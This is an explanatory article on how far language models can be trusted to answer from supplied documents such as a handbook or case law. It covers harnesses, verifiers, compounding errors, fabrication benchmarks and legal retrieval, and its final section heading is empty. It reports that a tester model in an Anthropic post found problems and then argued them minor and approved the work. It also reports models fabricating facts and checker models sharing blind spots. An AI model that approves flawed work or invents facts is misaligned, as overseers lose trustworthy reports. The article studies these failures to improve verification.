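# Can language models be trusted to reason about a bounded set of facts? Harnesses, tools and verification

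## What it means to reason from a fixed set of facts

A large language model writes text by repeatedly predicting which word or piece of a word should come next. People increasingly ask these models about existing written material, such as a contract, a company's rules, court decisions or a program's source code. Such material is a bounded set of facts, a collection of statements, records or rules that someone fixed in advance and that determines which answers are right. Bounded sets are useful for testing how far a model can be trusted, because anyone with the material can in principle show what is wrong with a wrong answer. Programmers can also surround the model with software that finds the relevant pages, does calculations or checks the result, and much of the disagreement about trusting models is about how much of the work this software has to do.

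Take a staff handbook of ten pages. A rule on page 3 lets employees carry up to five days of unused leave into the next calendar year. A rule on page 8 withholds this from anyone still on probation on 31 December, and probation lasts six months. Ana joined the firm on 1 September and has four days left. May Ana carry them over? No, because Ana will have only four months' service at the end of the year. A person with the handbook open could settle this in two minutes, but a model can go wrong in at least five ways:

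1. Missed passage. The model only ever receives page 3, and answers yes.
2. Misreading. The model has page 8 but takes 31 December as the date by which Ana must use up the leave.
3. Bad inference. The model has both rules right and then miscounts, so that September to December comes out as six months.
4. Outside addition. The model answers that Ana may carry the days over with a manager's written approval. Plenty of firms have that rule. This handbook doesn't.
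5. Faulty source. The firm cut probation to three months in the spring and nobody updated page 8. The model answers no, just as the handbook requires, and Ana wrongly loses four days.

The invented approval rule is a fabrication, a specific fact presented as part of the supplied set when the set does not contain it. It would still be a fabrication if Ana's manager happened to have that power. With the faulty source, the model made no mistake. Its answer was grounded, meaning that the supplied facts fully supported it, but it was false because the source was wrong. An answer can also be true without being grounded. After the change to probation, a model that answered yes without seeing page 8 would be right by luck. Reasoning from a fixed set can at best produce grounded answers, and whether they are true depends on whoever maintains the set.

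### What happens when a model answers

A model's context is all the text it has when it answers: the instructions, the question, any pages of the handbook that the software has pasted in, and whatever the model has written so far. The software cuts this text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model uses the whole sequence to compute a probability for every token that might come next. The software picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the end, and runs the computation again until it picks a token that marks the end of the answer.

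No step in that loop looks up a rule or checks the finished answer against page 8. Including the handbook in the context affects the answer by making "No" a more probable next word. The model's training also affects the answer by changing these probabilities, and the training text included a great many other firms' handbooks. The probabilities combine both influences without recording which came from where, so a claim from outside the handbook reads as smoothly as a quotation from it.

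Newer models write out their reasoning at length before they answer, and they often check some of it as they go. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, searched model outputs for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96% of answers from the Qwen3 models and 73% of those from DeepSeek's, compared with 1–2% for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. This checking helps, but a model that starts with a misunderstanding still has it when it checks its work.

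### What retrieval, tools, harnesses and verifiers add

The software around a model is its harness, also called a scaffold. It chooses what the model sees, runs programs for it, retries, stops it and checks its output. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent (a system that acts in steps toward a goal) as a model plus a harness, and divides the harness into six parts: what the model observes, what goes into its context, the loop that controls the run, the actions open to it, the records kept between steps, and verification. According to the paper, selecting better context can supply knowledge the model lacks, which rewording the question cannot do. But selecting context changes only the input, so it provides no way to notice a mistake afterwards. The harness has to feed results back to make that possible.

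Retrieval means fetching passages from a larger collection and placing them in the context. A harness can load all of a ten-page handbook without retrieval, which ensures that no passage is missing from the context, though the model may still overlook one. Retrieval becomes necessary when a collection is too large to load in full, such as ten thousand pages of case law.

A tool is a program that the model can call, such as a search engine, a calculator or a database. Bowers and Ludäscher give an example in *Towards Trustworthy AI Results using Evidence Structures*. A Claude model answered whether 131 is prime by trying the small divisors itself, but wrote and ran a short program when asked about 474,397,531. Similarly, a calendar program would calculate Ana's months of service correctly, provided that the model passes it the right dates.

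A verifier is anything outside the answering step that accepts or rejects the output: a program, another model or a person. Verifiers are useful largely because checking an answer is often easier than finding one. Bowers and Ludäscher's example goes on to give a certificate for the large prime, a few numbers that a sceptic can test with elementary arithmetic without trusting the model. A simpler equivalent for Ana is an answer that quotes page 8, which a program can match word for word against the handbook.

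| Failure | Retrieval | Tools | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed passage | Can cure it or cause it | A search tool gives a second chance | Catches it only by searching the handbook afresh |
| Misreading | No help | Little help | Can catch it by rereading the rule |
| Bad inference | No help | Can cure it where the step is a calculation | Can catch it, best by recomputing |
| Outside addition | Helps somewhat, by supplying the real text | Little help | Can catch it by matching every claim to a passage |
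| Faulty source | No help, unless a newer version is in the collection | Helps only if the tool reaches a better record | Needs evidence from outside the handbook |

Of the errors in the table, the missed passage is the hard one for verifiers to catch. Suppose the model answers yes and quotes page 3. A checker that looks only at what the answer cites will pass it, because the quotation is genuine and the rule does allow five days. Yin (2026), in *Grading the Graders*, calls this the completeness blind spot: confirming the listed candidates does not show that none is missing. The paper is mainly conceptual, but this point holds without an experiment.

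Programs are the strictest verifiers, but they depend on a correct translation of the text into logic. Before a program can apply page 8, somebody has to translate it and decide, for example, whether "on probation" covers an employee whose probation the firm has extended. If the translation is wrong, the program will still apply it exactly. The difference in meaning between a sentence and its translation is called the formalisation gap.

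### The arithmetic of errors

Suppose the firm has 100 employees and wants the whole year-end list to be right. If the model gets each entry right with probability 99%, and the errors are independent, the chance that all 100 are right is 0.99^100, or about 37%. In general, t independent steps, each with accuracy p, all succeed with probability p^t. At 99.9% accuracy per step, the chance that 100 steps all succeed is about 90%.

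Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turned the formula round to ask how many steps a model can manage before its chance of a perfect run falls to some level s. The answer is ln(s)/ln(p). At even odds that gives 69 steps for a model with 99% accuracy per step and 693 for one with 99.9%, so an improvement that looks trivial on a test of single questions makes the feasible task ten times as long. (A related measure, the time horizon, expresses the length of a task in human working time.)

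The formula p^t assumes that accuracy stays constant, that steps are independent and that the model never repairs a mistake. Sinha and colleagues tested how well these assumptions hold with a very tightly bounded set of facts. They gave models a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with numbers, named a word at each turn, and asked for the running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right. But even the best of the first group tested, Qwen3-32B answering without written working, had made a mistake in more than half its runs within 15 turns. When the researchers planted wrong totals in the earlier turns, accuracy on later turns dropped further, so earlier errors made later ones more likely. Models that reasoned before answering did not show this effect. The formula can therefore overestimate accuracy when one mistake makes the next more likely, and underestimate it when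 a model corrects its own mistakes.

Two more quantities describe repeated attempts at a single task. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. For independent attempts with success rate p, pass@k equals 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k equals p^k. A model that succeeds 90% of the time has a pass@5 of 99.999% and a pass^5 of 59%. Pass@k matters when there is a way to identify a successful attempt, as when a mathematician has a program that checks proofs. Pass^k matters when every attempt must succeed because nobody checks the results, as when an HR office gives each employee one unchecked answer.

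Those figures also assume that the failures are scattered. If the model always fails on the same tenth of questions and always succeeds on the rest, pass@5 and pass^5 are both 90%. Two models can therefore have the same accuracy, the average share of tasks done correctly, but differ in reliability, which is how consistently, robustly and predictably a system succeeds. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that steady failures are better for the firm, since it can find the bad tenth and route those questions to a person. They ran every task five times and switched off deliberate randomness wherever the provider allowed it, but the models still often succeeded on one run and failed on the next.

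Suppose a model answers 10,000 questions, 95% of them correctly, and a verifier then checks the answers. If the verifier accepts 98% of the 9,500 right answers, it accepts 9,310. If it catches 90% of the 500 wrong answers, it accepts the other 50, and about 0.5% of accepted answers are wrong. If it catches only 40%, it accepts 300 wrong answers, and about 3% of accepted answers are wrong. The share of wrong answers that a verifier accepts is its false acceptance rate, which is 10% in the first case and 60% in the second. Lu and colleagues define the benefit of a verifier as the accuracy of the accepted answers minus the accuracy of the model alone, which is 4.5 percentage points in the first case and 1.9 in the second.

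That difference becomes much larger over a long task. On a task of 100 steps, the unaided model finishes without an error 0.6% of the time. If the harness retries each step until the checker accepts it, the model does so 4% of the time with the poor checker and 59% with the good one.

Sharing the model's blind spots is the main thing that makes a checker poor. If the model reads "31 December" as a deadline for taking leave, a second copy of the same model may well read it that way too. Lu and colleagues tested 37 open models, none larger than 72 billion parameters, and found that a model is more inclined to accept a wrong answer when it comes from itself or a closely related model. Checkers from a different family of models did better. Checkers also did better on mathematics and logic puzzles, where testing a solution is easier than finding one. On questions of factual knowledge, the checker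 needs much the same knowledge as the answerer. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a paper on models that cross-examine one another, found an extreme case on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, where the checking model's verdicts were little better than chance.

Yin points out that a second model is external to the first without being independent of it, and choosing one from another company may not solve the problem. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge which of two responses was better. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but all three made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would, and they supplied an estimated 1.4 judges' worth of independent evidence. Checking an answer against a handbook is a different task, so the 7.7 figure shouldn't be applied to it. Models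 doing that task probably still share errors more often than independent checkers would, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) had already found that more accurate models overlap more in their mistakes.

### Must there be an outside check?

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, has made the best-known case that language models need external programs to check their reasoning. In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) start from the fact that a model spends the same computation on each token however hard the question is, which a system that reasoned from principles would not do. They conclude that models retrieve approximate answers from memory. If so, there is no basis for expecting a model to check answers to problems it could not solve, because checking is easier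 than solving only for a system that actually works through the check. In their tests, GPT-4 did worse at colouring graphs when it criticised its own attempts, because it failed to recognise correct colourings and moved on to wrong ones. They propose that the model suggest plans and that sound external critics (programs that never pass a wrong plan) test each one and send back the faults, so that any guarantee comes from the critics.

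Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the field, reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. According to The Star's *Generative AI's most prominent sceptic doubles down* (2025), Marcus holds that generative AI still fabricates information and that too much office work depends on correct answers for this to be acceptable. He favours neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit logic. His July 2024 forecast that generative AI would soon collapse was wrong, but his argument about correct answers doesn't depend on it.

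Kambhampati claims that language models can't plan and that they can't guarantee correct answers. The first claim was about the models of early 2024. Models that reason at length before answering have since weakened it, along with his premise about fixed computation. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) reported that o1, an early model of this kind from OpenAI, planned much better but still came with no guarantee, and it recommended the same external critics. The second claim holds however much scores improve, because even a record of 99.99% correct answers doesn't prove that the next answer is right.

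The opposing view, found more in engineering practice than in position papers, is that errors are falling fast enough for outside checks to matter less and less. In an engineering post of March 2026, Prithvi Rajasekaran of Anthropic described building whole applications with one model instance that wrote code and another that tested it. The tester caught faults, but only after several rounds of tuning, because at first it would find a problem, argue that it was minor and approve the work. When a stronger model became available, the tester became "unnecessary overhead" for tasks the new model handled well alone, though it still helped with tasks at the edge of the model's abilities. Rajasekaran concluded that every part of a harness encodes an assumption about what the model can't do, and that these assumptions become outdated.

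The arithmetic supports this up to a point. Over 10,000 answers from the 95% model, the good checker above rejects 190 right answers and stops 450 wrong ones, which most firms would accept. If the model is right 99.99% of the time, the same checker rejects 200 right answers and stops, on average, 0.9 of a wrong one. Someone has to deal with those 200, and will soon learn to approve rejected answers without checking them. The problem is that this checker rejects 2% of right answers. A program that compares quotations with the handbook makes almost no false alarms and costs almost nothing to run, so it can stay worthwhile even when the model is so accurate that a second model is no longer worth using as a checker.

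Other evidence partly supports each camp. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Model*, found that elaborate harnesses add less as models improve when the task is to repair a reported software fault, but that on more open-ended programming the stronger models can be the ones that benefit. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) offers a plausible reason, which is that parts that make up for a model's weakness tend to become unnecessary, while parts that organise the work, such as separate roles or a limit on how much each agent has to keep in view, may still be needed. Rabanser and colleagues address the objection that capable models will be reliable anyway. They accept this for a model that is never wrong, but reply that current models are far from that and that reliability improved much less than accuracy over 24 months of releases.

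The most direct way to decide between the positions is to remove the check from a working system, repeat this with successive models, and count how many more wrong answers get through each time. If that number falls toward zero on questions that matter, the optimists are right in practice, even if correctness isn't guaranteed. The number should also fall on unfamiliar material, such as a handbook with a leave rule that no other firm has, because otherwise the model may be drawing on memory. It also matters whether the remaining errors are scattered or fall on the same questions each time, and whether the checkers make them too. If models and model-based checkers increasingly make the same errors, their agreement will look like a drop in errors when it isn't, and the case for checks by programs or people gets stronger.

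Establishing that a model has a very low error rate requires checking many answers. To conclude with 95% confidence that it errs less than once in 10,000 answers, one needs about 30,000 independent answers with no mistakes, and someone or something other than the model has to check them all.

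## Answering questions from supplied documents

The simplest way to use a model on a document is to paste the whole text into the context and ask a question, with no tools and no checker. Measuring how often this goes wrong requires marking thousands of answers. Marking by hand is slow, so many researchers use another model, which also makes mistakes. Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, avoided this problem by deciding the answers before producing the documents.

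### Documents built from a database

Roig filled a database with made-up entities and facts about them. A program then slotted those records into templates to produce readable documents, without using a language model. The questions came from the same database. If Ana's firm were one of the made-up entities, the database would hold a row with her name and a start date of 1 September, and a template would turn that row into a letter of appointment. The right answer to "When did Ana start?" would be the date in the row, so a program could mark the answer without any judgement.

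It is harder to establish what a document leaves out, for example that three hundred pages of real correspondence never mention a particular person. Here the database lists everything the documents contain, so if a name isn't in the database, it isn't in the documents, and any specific answer about that person is a fabrication.

Some of Roig's questions required a fact from a single document, and others required several documents, for example to count things or add them up. The rest were probes with no answer in the text, because they were about an entity that did not exist or a detail missing from a particular document. The fabrication rate is a model's error rate on these probes.

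Roig tested 35 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, by having them answer questions on 32,000 tokens of documents (roughly 50 pages of English). He also tested 26 of them on 128,000 tokens (about 200 pages) and 11 on 200,000 (about 300 pages), leaving out models that didn't support those lengths. The models processed 172 billion tokens in total, nearly all of them from repeated readings of the documents. The table below shows some of the results. Llama is Meta's family of models, and the others in the table are Chinese.

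| Model | Fabrication at 32,000 tokens | At 128,000 | At 200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.5 | 1.19% | 3.19% | Not tested |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 6.35% | 7.36% | Not tested |
| MiniMax M2 | 6.55% | 7.22% | Not tested |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 7.04% | 7.99% | 10.25% |
| GLM 4.6 | 7.04% | 13.75% | 69.53% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 26.51% | 30.62% | Not tested |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 49.50% | 56.67% | Not tested |

GLM 4.5 did best, though its fabrication rate nearly tripled between 50 pages and 200. At the shortest length, most of the other leading models fabricated on 5–7% of probes, and the median model on about 25%. These figures are flattering because Roig used the setting that gave each model the fewest fabrications, and an ordinary user wouldn't know which setting to choose.

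At 200,000 tokens, all eleven models tested were above 10%. This finding is a little weaker than it looks, because only one of the five models that had stayed under 10% at 128,000 tokens, Qwen3 Next, was tested at the longer length. GLM 4.5, which could not be tested at 200,000 tokens, might have stayed below 10%.

These percentages are shares of the probes. If one question in twenty asks for something the documents don't contain, a model that fabricates on 7% of such questions adds a fabricated answer to about 0.35% of all questions, and the median model to about 1.25%. The share of unanswerable questions depends heavily on the job. It will be low for someone who looks up dates in personnel files, and very high for a lawyer who checks a stack of contracts for a clause that most of them lack.

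### Finding facts and declining to invent them

Roig found that models that did well on the lookups often did not do well on the probes. GLM 4.5 Air and Llama 3.1 70B were almost equally good at finding facts in a single document, with 91% and 90% correct, but on the probes GLM 4.5 Air fabricated 3% of the time and Llama 3.1 70B half the time.

The two scores can differ widely because a model that answers every question could get full marks on the lookups and fail every probe, while one that always declines would do the reverse. Lookup scores therefore don't measure how readily a model invents answers. The tasks also differ in difficulty, because a model needs only one matching passage to answer a lookup but must search the whole text and find nothing to decline correctly.

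The abilities are somewhat related, since all seven models that fabricated on fewer than 10% of probes at the shortest length also found more than 91% of the facts. But many models found the facts and still fabricated, and size didn't explain which ones did. The largest Llama fabricated almost four times as often as Qwen3 Next, a much smaller model. Roig concludes that resistance to fabrication comes from how a company trains its models, which is plausible, although the study didn't examine training. A firm that tested models only on answerable questions would rate GLM 4.5 Air and Llama 3.1 70B as equals.

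Roig also varied the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks the next token. At zero the model always picks the most probable token, and people often recommend this setting for factual work. Roig argues that zero can make fabrication worse, because some higher temperature gave the lowest fabrication rate in 53% of 90 combinations of model, length and hardware. This is weak evidence, because zero was only one of four settings tested. If temperature made no difference, zero would have had the lowest rate in about a quarter of the combinations, but it did in 47%.

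For most models, the choice of temperature changed overall accuracy by only a couple of percentage points, but it had a much clearer effect on endless loops. On long documents, a model sometimes starts to repeat itself and never stops, and at temperature zero it has no random variation to break the pattern. With 128,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B did this on 14% of questions at temperature zero and 2% at temperature one.

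These results call for caution. Roig works at an AI company, Kamiwaza AI, and devised the testing method, which nobody else has yet used to replicate the findings. All the documents were in English. They were also made from templates, so they resemble one another more than real documents do, which may make them easier to mix up. But the entities are invented, which makes the test easier in another way, because models can't confuse the text with anything they learned about those entities in training.

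### Frontier models on summaries and long answers

Roig tested none of the closed models that most people use, such as GPT, Claude and Gemini. Evidence about those comes mainly from tests graded by other models. Vectara, which sells tools for detecting and correcting hallucinations, runs a well-known leaderboard of how faithfully models summarise. It relaunched the leaderboard in late 2025 with more than 7,700 articles of up to 32,000 tokens, about half of them difficult material such as technical manuals. Vectara prompts each model to use only the passage, infer nothing and keep the summary to a fifth of the original length. Its own detection model then scores each summary from 0 to 1, and Vectara counts anything below 0.5 as hallucinated.

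Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small, cheap model, had the lowest rate, at 3.3%. Gemini 3 Pro, newly released and far better at reasoning, had a rate of 13.6%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1, all strong reasoning models, also had rates above 10%.

Vectara reported this pattern but didn't test what causes it. The rule against inference probably explains part of it. If a summary of Ana's handbook says that someone who joins in September can't carry leave over, that conclusion is sound, but it counts as an error because the handbook doesn't state it. A model trained to draw conclusions will make more of these errors, though it would be right to include the same conclusion in an answer to Ana's question. Human annotators disagree about whether some additions of this kind should count as errors.

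Summary length may also matter. If each statement in a summary has a 0.5% chance of being unsupported, a summary of ten statements has about a 5% chance of containing at least one unsupported statement, and a summary of 25 has about a 12% chance. Vectara publishes the average length of each model's summaries but does not adjust the rate for it. A model that writes longer summaries can therefore look more than twice as unreliable as another model whose statements are equally likely to be supported.

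Other tests don't support the idea that reasoning as such makes models less faithful. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, by Tamber, Bao and colleagues, describes FaithJudge, a second judge developed at Vectara, which prompts a model with examples of errors that people have already marked. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means answering from retrieved passages.) On the *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025), the reasoning models Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 had hallucination rates of 6.7% and 9.8%, while GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, which answer without long reasoning, had rates of about 16%.

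In Google's FACTS Grounding test, models write long answers to requests about a supplied document. Several models judge the responses, first rejecting those that don't address the request and then checking whether the document supports everything in the rest (*The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*, 2025). The best score was 83.6% when Google DeepMind (2024) launched the test. A year later, *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) reported a best score of only 74.2% on a second version, by Gemini 2.5 Pro. The drop is more likely due to the second version's new judges than to a decline in the models.

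Newer models weren't consistently better on the second version. Gemini 3 Pro scored 69.0%, below its predecessor, and GPT-5.1 scored 50.0% where GPT-5 had scored 69.6%. Reasoning didn't have a consistent effect either. The older GPT-4.1 scored 45.6%, well below GPT-5, but o3, another OpenAI reasoning model, scored 36.2%.

The reliability of such scores depends on the judges. Cheng and colleagues compared the judge with human annotators for a different part of the suite, which tests answers about images. The judge caught 78% of the contradictions that people had found, and raised a false alarm in about 18% of the cases where they had found none. A judge that made errors at those rates on whole answers would give a flawless model a score of 82%, and a model with 5% bad answers a score of 79%. The judges for documents may be more accurate. Still, a judged test is better suited to ranking models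 than to measuring an error rate of 1%, which Roig's program could measure.

These scores date from 2024 and 2025, so the models tested were well behind those of late 2026. The scores are also for long pieces of writing, which fail if even one sentence is unsupported. A model has fewer chances to go wrong in a short answer to a narrow question.

### Why models fabricate

Length is the most visible cause in Roig's data. A model draws on earlier text through attention, which gives each earlier token a weight, and the weights add up to one. In 300 pages, the relevant sentence shares that total weight with about six times as much other text as in 50, and some of that text will closely resemble it. Earlier research that Roig cites found that models have particular trouble with information in the middle of a long context.

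Accuracy falls most on questions that need many documents, because the model has to find every relevant passage and one omission makes the total wrong. Qwen3 Coder 480B got 93% of these questions right at 32,000 tokens and 61% at 200,000. At 200,000 tokens, it still got 82% of single-document lookups right. GLM 4.6's overall accuracy fell from 86% at 128,000 tokens to 38% at 200,000, which is harder to explain because the drop is much too sudden for a gradual dilution of attention. The model may have seen few texts of that length in training, but Roig didn't establish the reason.

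A model can also answer from what it learned about other handbooks in training instead of from the handbook it was given. The risk is greatest where the document is unusual, such as when it sets a six-month probation and most firms set three, and these unusual details are often what people need to look up. Roig's invented entities avoid this conflict almost entirely. A good way to measure the problem would be to change a familiar fact in a real document and count how often the model's answers follow the changed text.

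Another cause is that the usual ways of scoring models reward guessing. Kalai and colleagues made this argument in 2025, and *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a paper about testing what models know, took it up. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of guessing right scores 0.1 points on average by guessing and none by abstaining, so guessing is always the better choice. If the test instead deducts c points for each wrong answer, a guess that is right with probability p scores p − c(1 − p) points on average, which is above zero only if p is greater than c/(1 + c). The model should then answer only when its chance of being right is above 50% if the penalty is one point, or above 75% if the penalty is three.

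A model trained or selected on tests that don't penalize wrong answers will tend to answer even when it doesn't know the answer. Training on reading tests can have the same effect if every question has an answer in the passage, because the model never gets credit for saying that the passage doesn't contain one. Differences in how companies handle this would be consistent with Roig's finding that some model families fabricate far less than others.

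### Answering from memory

*AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a test by the model-testing company Artificial Analysis, gives the model no document, so it must rely on what it learned in training. Correct answers raise the net score, wrong answers lower it, and declining to answer leaves it unchanged. The scale runs from −100 to 100, and a model with as many wrong answers as right ones gets 0.

The test also has a "hallucination rate", which measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't give the right one. It is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of responses that were wrong, partly right or declined. If a model gets 60 questions out of 100 right, gets 10 wrong and declines 30, its hallucination rate is 10/40, or 25%, even though it answered only a tenth of the questions wrongly.

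In October 2026 Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, and a net score of 46. If the net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, as the description implies, Fable got about 22% of the questions wrong and had a hallucination rate close to 70%. Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%, so by the same arithmetic it got about 59% right and 5% wrong. Gemini is the better choice for anyone who will act on the answers without checking them, even though it gets fewer right.

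However, the hallucination rate shouldn't be read alone, because a model can keep it low by declining to answer nearly every question. On the earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page lists the lowest rate as 1%, for a very small model called MiniCPM5-1B. A rate that low means the model gave almost no wrong answers to the questions it couldn't get right.

Models have improved quickly on this test. When it launched in November 2025, the best net score was 4.8 and only three models scored above zero. A year later, the best score was 54, on a version from which Artificial Analysis had removed questions that had become too easy.

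Supplying the source reduces fabrication, but less than one might hope. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* reports a test by Fan and colleagues that ran models with and without web search. On research questions, search cut Claude Opus 4.5's rate of citing wrong or nonexistent references from 38.6% to 7%. Its rate of making claims that the cited source didn't support fell from 83.9% to 29.5%. GPT-5.2 Thinking's rate of unsupported claims was still 51.6% with search. Error rates also rose in later rounds of a conversation, when the context included the model's own earlier mistakes.

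The percentages from the different tests can't be compared directly, because each is a share of something different.

| Test | What the percentage measures | Some results |
|---|---|---|
| Roig | Errors on questions that the documents don't answer | 1.19% for the best model on about 50 pages, about 25% for the median |
| Vectara | Summaries that a detector flags, out of all summaries produced | 3.3% for the best model, 13.6% for Gemini 3 Pro |
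| Cheng and colleagues | Long answers that the judges accept as grounded | 74.2% for the best model |
| Artificial Analysis | Wrong answers from memory, out of all responses that weren't correct | 4% for the lowest, Gemini 4 Argon |

### Reducing fabrication without retraining the model

The easiest remedy is to tell the model that it may decline. Vectara's prompt gives the model the exact sentence to use when the text is insufficient. The model may then decline questions it could have answered, so Vectara also publishes the share of articles that each model agreed to summarise, and it kept models below 95% out of its top 25.

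A firm can use its own handbook to test whether a model answers questions the handbook covers and declines those it doesn't. The firm asks questions that the handbook answers, then removes every passage about the subject of each question and asks again. The second time, the correct response is always that the handbook doesn't cover the matter. This applies Roig's probes to real documents, and the only judge it needs is a program that recognises the agreed sentence.

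Asking the model to quote the relevant passage before it answers helps in two ways. It places the passage in the context just before the answer, instead of 200 pages earlier. It also lets a program check the quotation word for word, which is especially useful against fabrication because there is no genuine passage to quote about a nonexistent entity. A reference alone is a much weaker safeguard. With web search, most of Claude Opus 4.5's references were real, but it often attached claims to them that the sources didn't support. Even an exact quotation doesn't prove that the conclusion follows from it, or that nobody has tampered with the document.

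With a long document, the harness can also keep the text out of the context and let the model search it with code. The model writes a short program to find "probation" or "carry over", reads the paragraphs around each match, and searches again if it needs more, so it reads a few pages rather than 300. In Roig's figures, Qwen3 Coder 480B answered 91% of all questions correctly at 32,000 tokens and 72% at 200,000, which gives an idea of how much a shorter context could help. Code is also good at counting, where long contexts reduce accuracy the most. If a search for a name returns nothing, that is fairly strong evidence that the name isn't in the document.

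But such a search depends on the wording. A search for "annual leave" will miss a page headed "holiday entitlement", and a model that relies on the empty result will wrongly report that the handbook has no rule. The problem is much larger for collections too big to fit in any context window, such as a body of case law.

The remaining option is to run a detector, a model that compares each answer with the source and flags unsupported claims. Several companies sell detectors. The one described in Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG* takes a candidate answer and a list of facts to check it against. A detector's precision is the share of flagged answers that contain a hallucination, and its recall is the share of hallucinated answers that it flags. Its false acceptance rate is 100% minus recall.

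Many detectors miss most of the hallucinated answers in a test set called RAGTruth++. Wizwand's *Answer-level hallucination detection on RAGTruth ++*, a table of results collected from elsewhere, lists Vectara's detector with a precision of 100% and a recall of 26.9%. Every answer it flagged was hallucinated, but it missed 73% of the hallucinated answers. Two other detectors, Lettuce and MetaQA, had a recall of 23% and 22%. The best in the table, RT4CHART, had a recall of 71.8% and a precision of 84.5%. If the detector behind Vectara's leaderboard misses a similar share of hallucinations in summaries, the true hallucination rates are much higher than the published ones.

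Suppose 50 of 1,000 answers contain a fabrication. A detector with Vectara's recall would catch 13 of them, lowering the share of accepted answers that contain one from 5% to 3.7%. RT4CHART would catch 36 and lower the share to about 1.5%. A larger share of RT4CHART's flags would probably be false alarms than its test precision suggests, because hallucinations are likely to be rarer in ordinary use than in a test set made to contain them.

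## Legal research with retrieval

Published case law, unlike a staff handbook, is too large to fit in a model's context. Harvey, a company that sells AI tools to lawyers, gives its customers access to more than 9 million American court opinions. If the average opinion is 4,000 tokens long, the collection totals 36 billion tokens, or 36,000 times what a million-token context can hold. Case law is still a bounded set, because the courts have issued only certain decisions by any given day, though lawyers argue about what those decisions mean far more than an HR office argues about its handbook. A search program has to pick out a few pages for the model to read, and nothing on those pages shows what the search missed.

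### From a question to a cited answer

Under *Chevron*, a 1984 Supreme Court decision, federal courts in the United States had to accept a government agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Court overruled *Chevron* in June 2024 in *Loper Bright*, so judges now decide for themselves what the statute means, although they may give some weight to the agency's view. If a lawyer asks about this rule, current models can probably answer correctly from training because the reversal is famous. They are much less likely to do so for the many obscure decisions that higher courts overturn, where a correct answer depends on the search finding the later ruling.

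Before anyone asks a question, a program splits every opinion into passages of perhaps a few hundred words, because a whole opinion covers many subjects and takes up a lot of context. *Loper Bright*, for example, includes a long dissent that defends the old rule, and a paragraph from the middle of it can read like a statement of the law when separated from the rest. The program therefore needs to label each passage with the case, the court, the date and whether it comes from the majority or a dissent. Without the label, a model can easily report the dissent's view as the ruling.

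The program then builds two indexes. The keyword index lists which passages contain each word, and the search gives rare words more weight, often roughly ln(N/n), where N is the number of passages and n is the number that contain the word. In a collection of 9 million passages, a word that appears in 900 gets a weight of about 9.2, and a word that appears in all of them gets zero. Keyword search works well for names and statute numbers, but badly when a judge uses different words from the lawyer. A search for "Chevron" also brings up lawsuits against the oil company.

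The other index is by meaning. An embedding model turns each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that passages about similar things get similar vectors. The search turns the question into a vector too, and compares it with each passage's vector by the cosine of the angle between them, (q · d)/(|q||d|), which is near 1 when the two point the same way and near 0 when they have little in common. This can find a passage about agencies' interpretations that never mentions *Chevron*. But a passage that requires courts to defer to agencies and one that forbids them to are about the same thing, so their vectors are close together. *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019) will also score well, because it addresses a different legal question, an agency's reading of its own regulations, in very similar words.

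The search now has two ranked lists to merge. A common method scores each passage by adding 1/(60 + rank) for each list it appears on. A passage ranked third on both lists scores 0.032, so it places above one that is ranked first on one list and missing from the other, which scores 0.016. Some systems then use a slower model to compare the top passages with the question and reorder them.

Ranking by relevance is the step most likely to go wrong on the *Chevron* question. Courts applied the old rule in thousands of opinions over four decades. Suppose that 2% of the closely matching passages date from after *Loper Bright*, and that the top ten are effectively a random draw from the matches. The chance that all ten predate the decision is 0.98^10, or about 82%. In that case, they would all be genuine and relevant but out of date. Sorting by date helps with this question but makes results worse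 for others, because many old decisions still bind the courts.

Next the software puts the best passages into the context with the question and an instruction to answer from those passages and cite them. It has to limit how much text it includes. A low limit may cut off an exception that the judge states three paragraphs later, and a high one brings back the difficulties models have with long documents.

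Finally, the model writes the answer and attaches the citations. It can misread or fabricate even when it has the right text. It can also cite a real case for a claim the case doesn't support, for example by stating that courts must accept an agency's reading of a statute and citing *Kisor*.

If all the passages predate 2024 and the model answers yes, the passages fully support its answer, but the case law as a whole does not. Reading the passages more accurately wouldn't help much, because they don't include the overruling decision. The model would have to remember that decision or search again. Many newer systems let the model run several searches and check the results in between, so it could search specifically for later decisions that overruled *Chevron*.

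### How well legal tools have done

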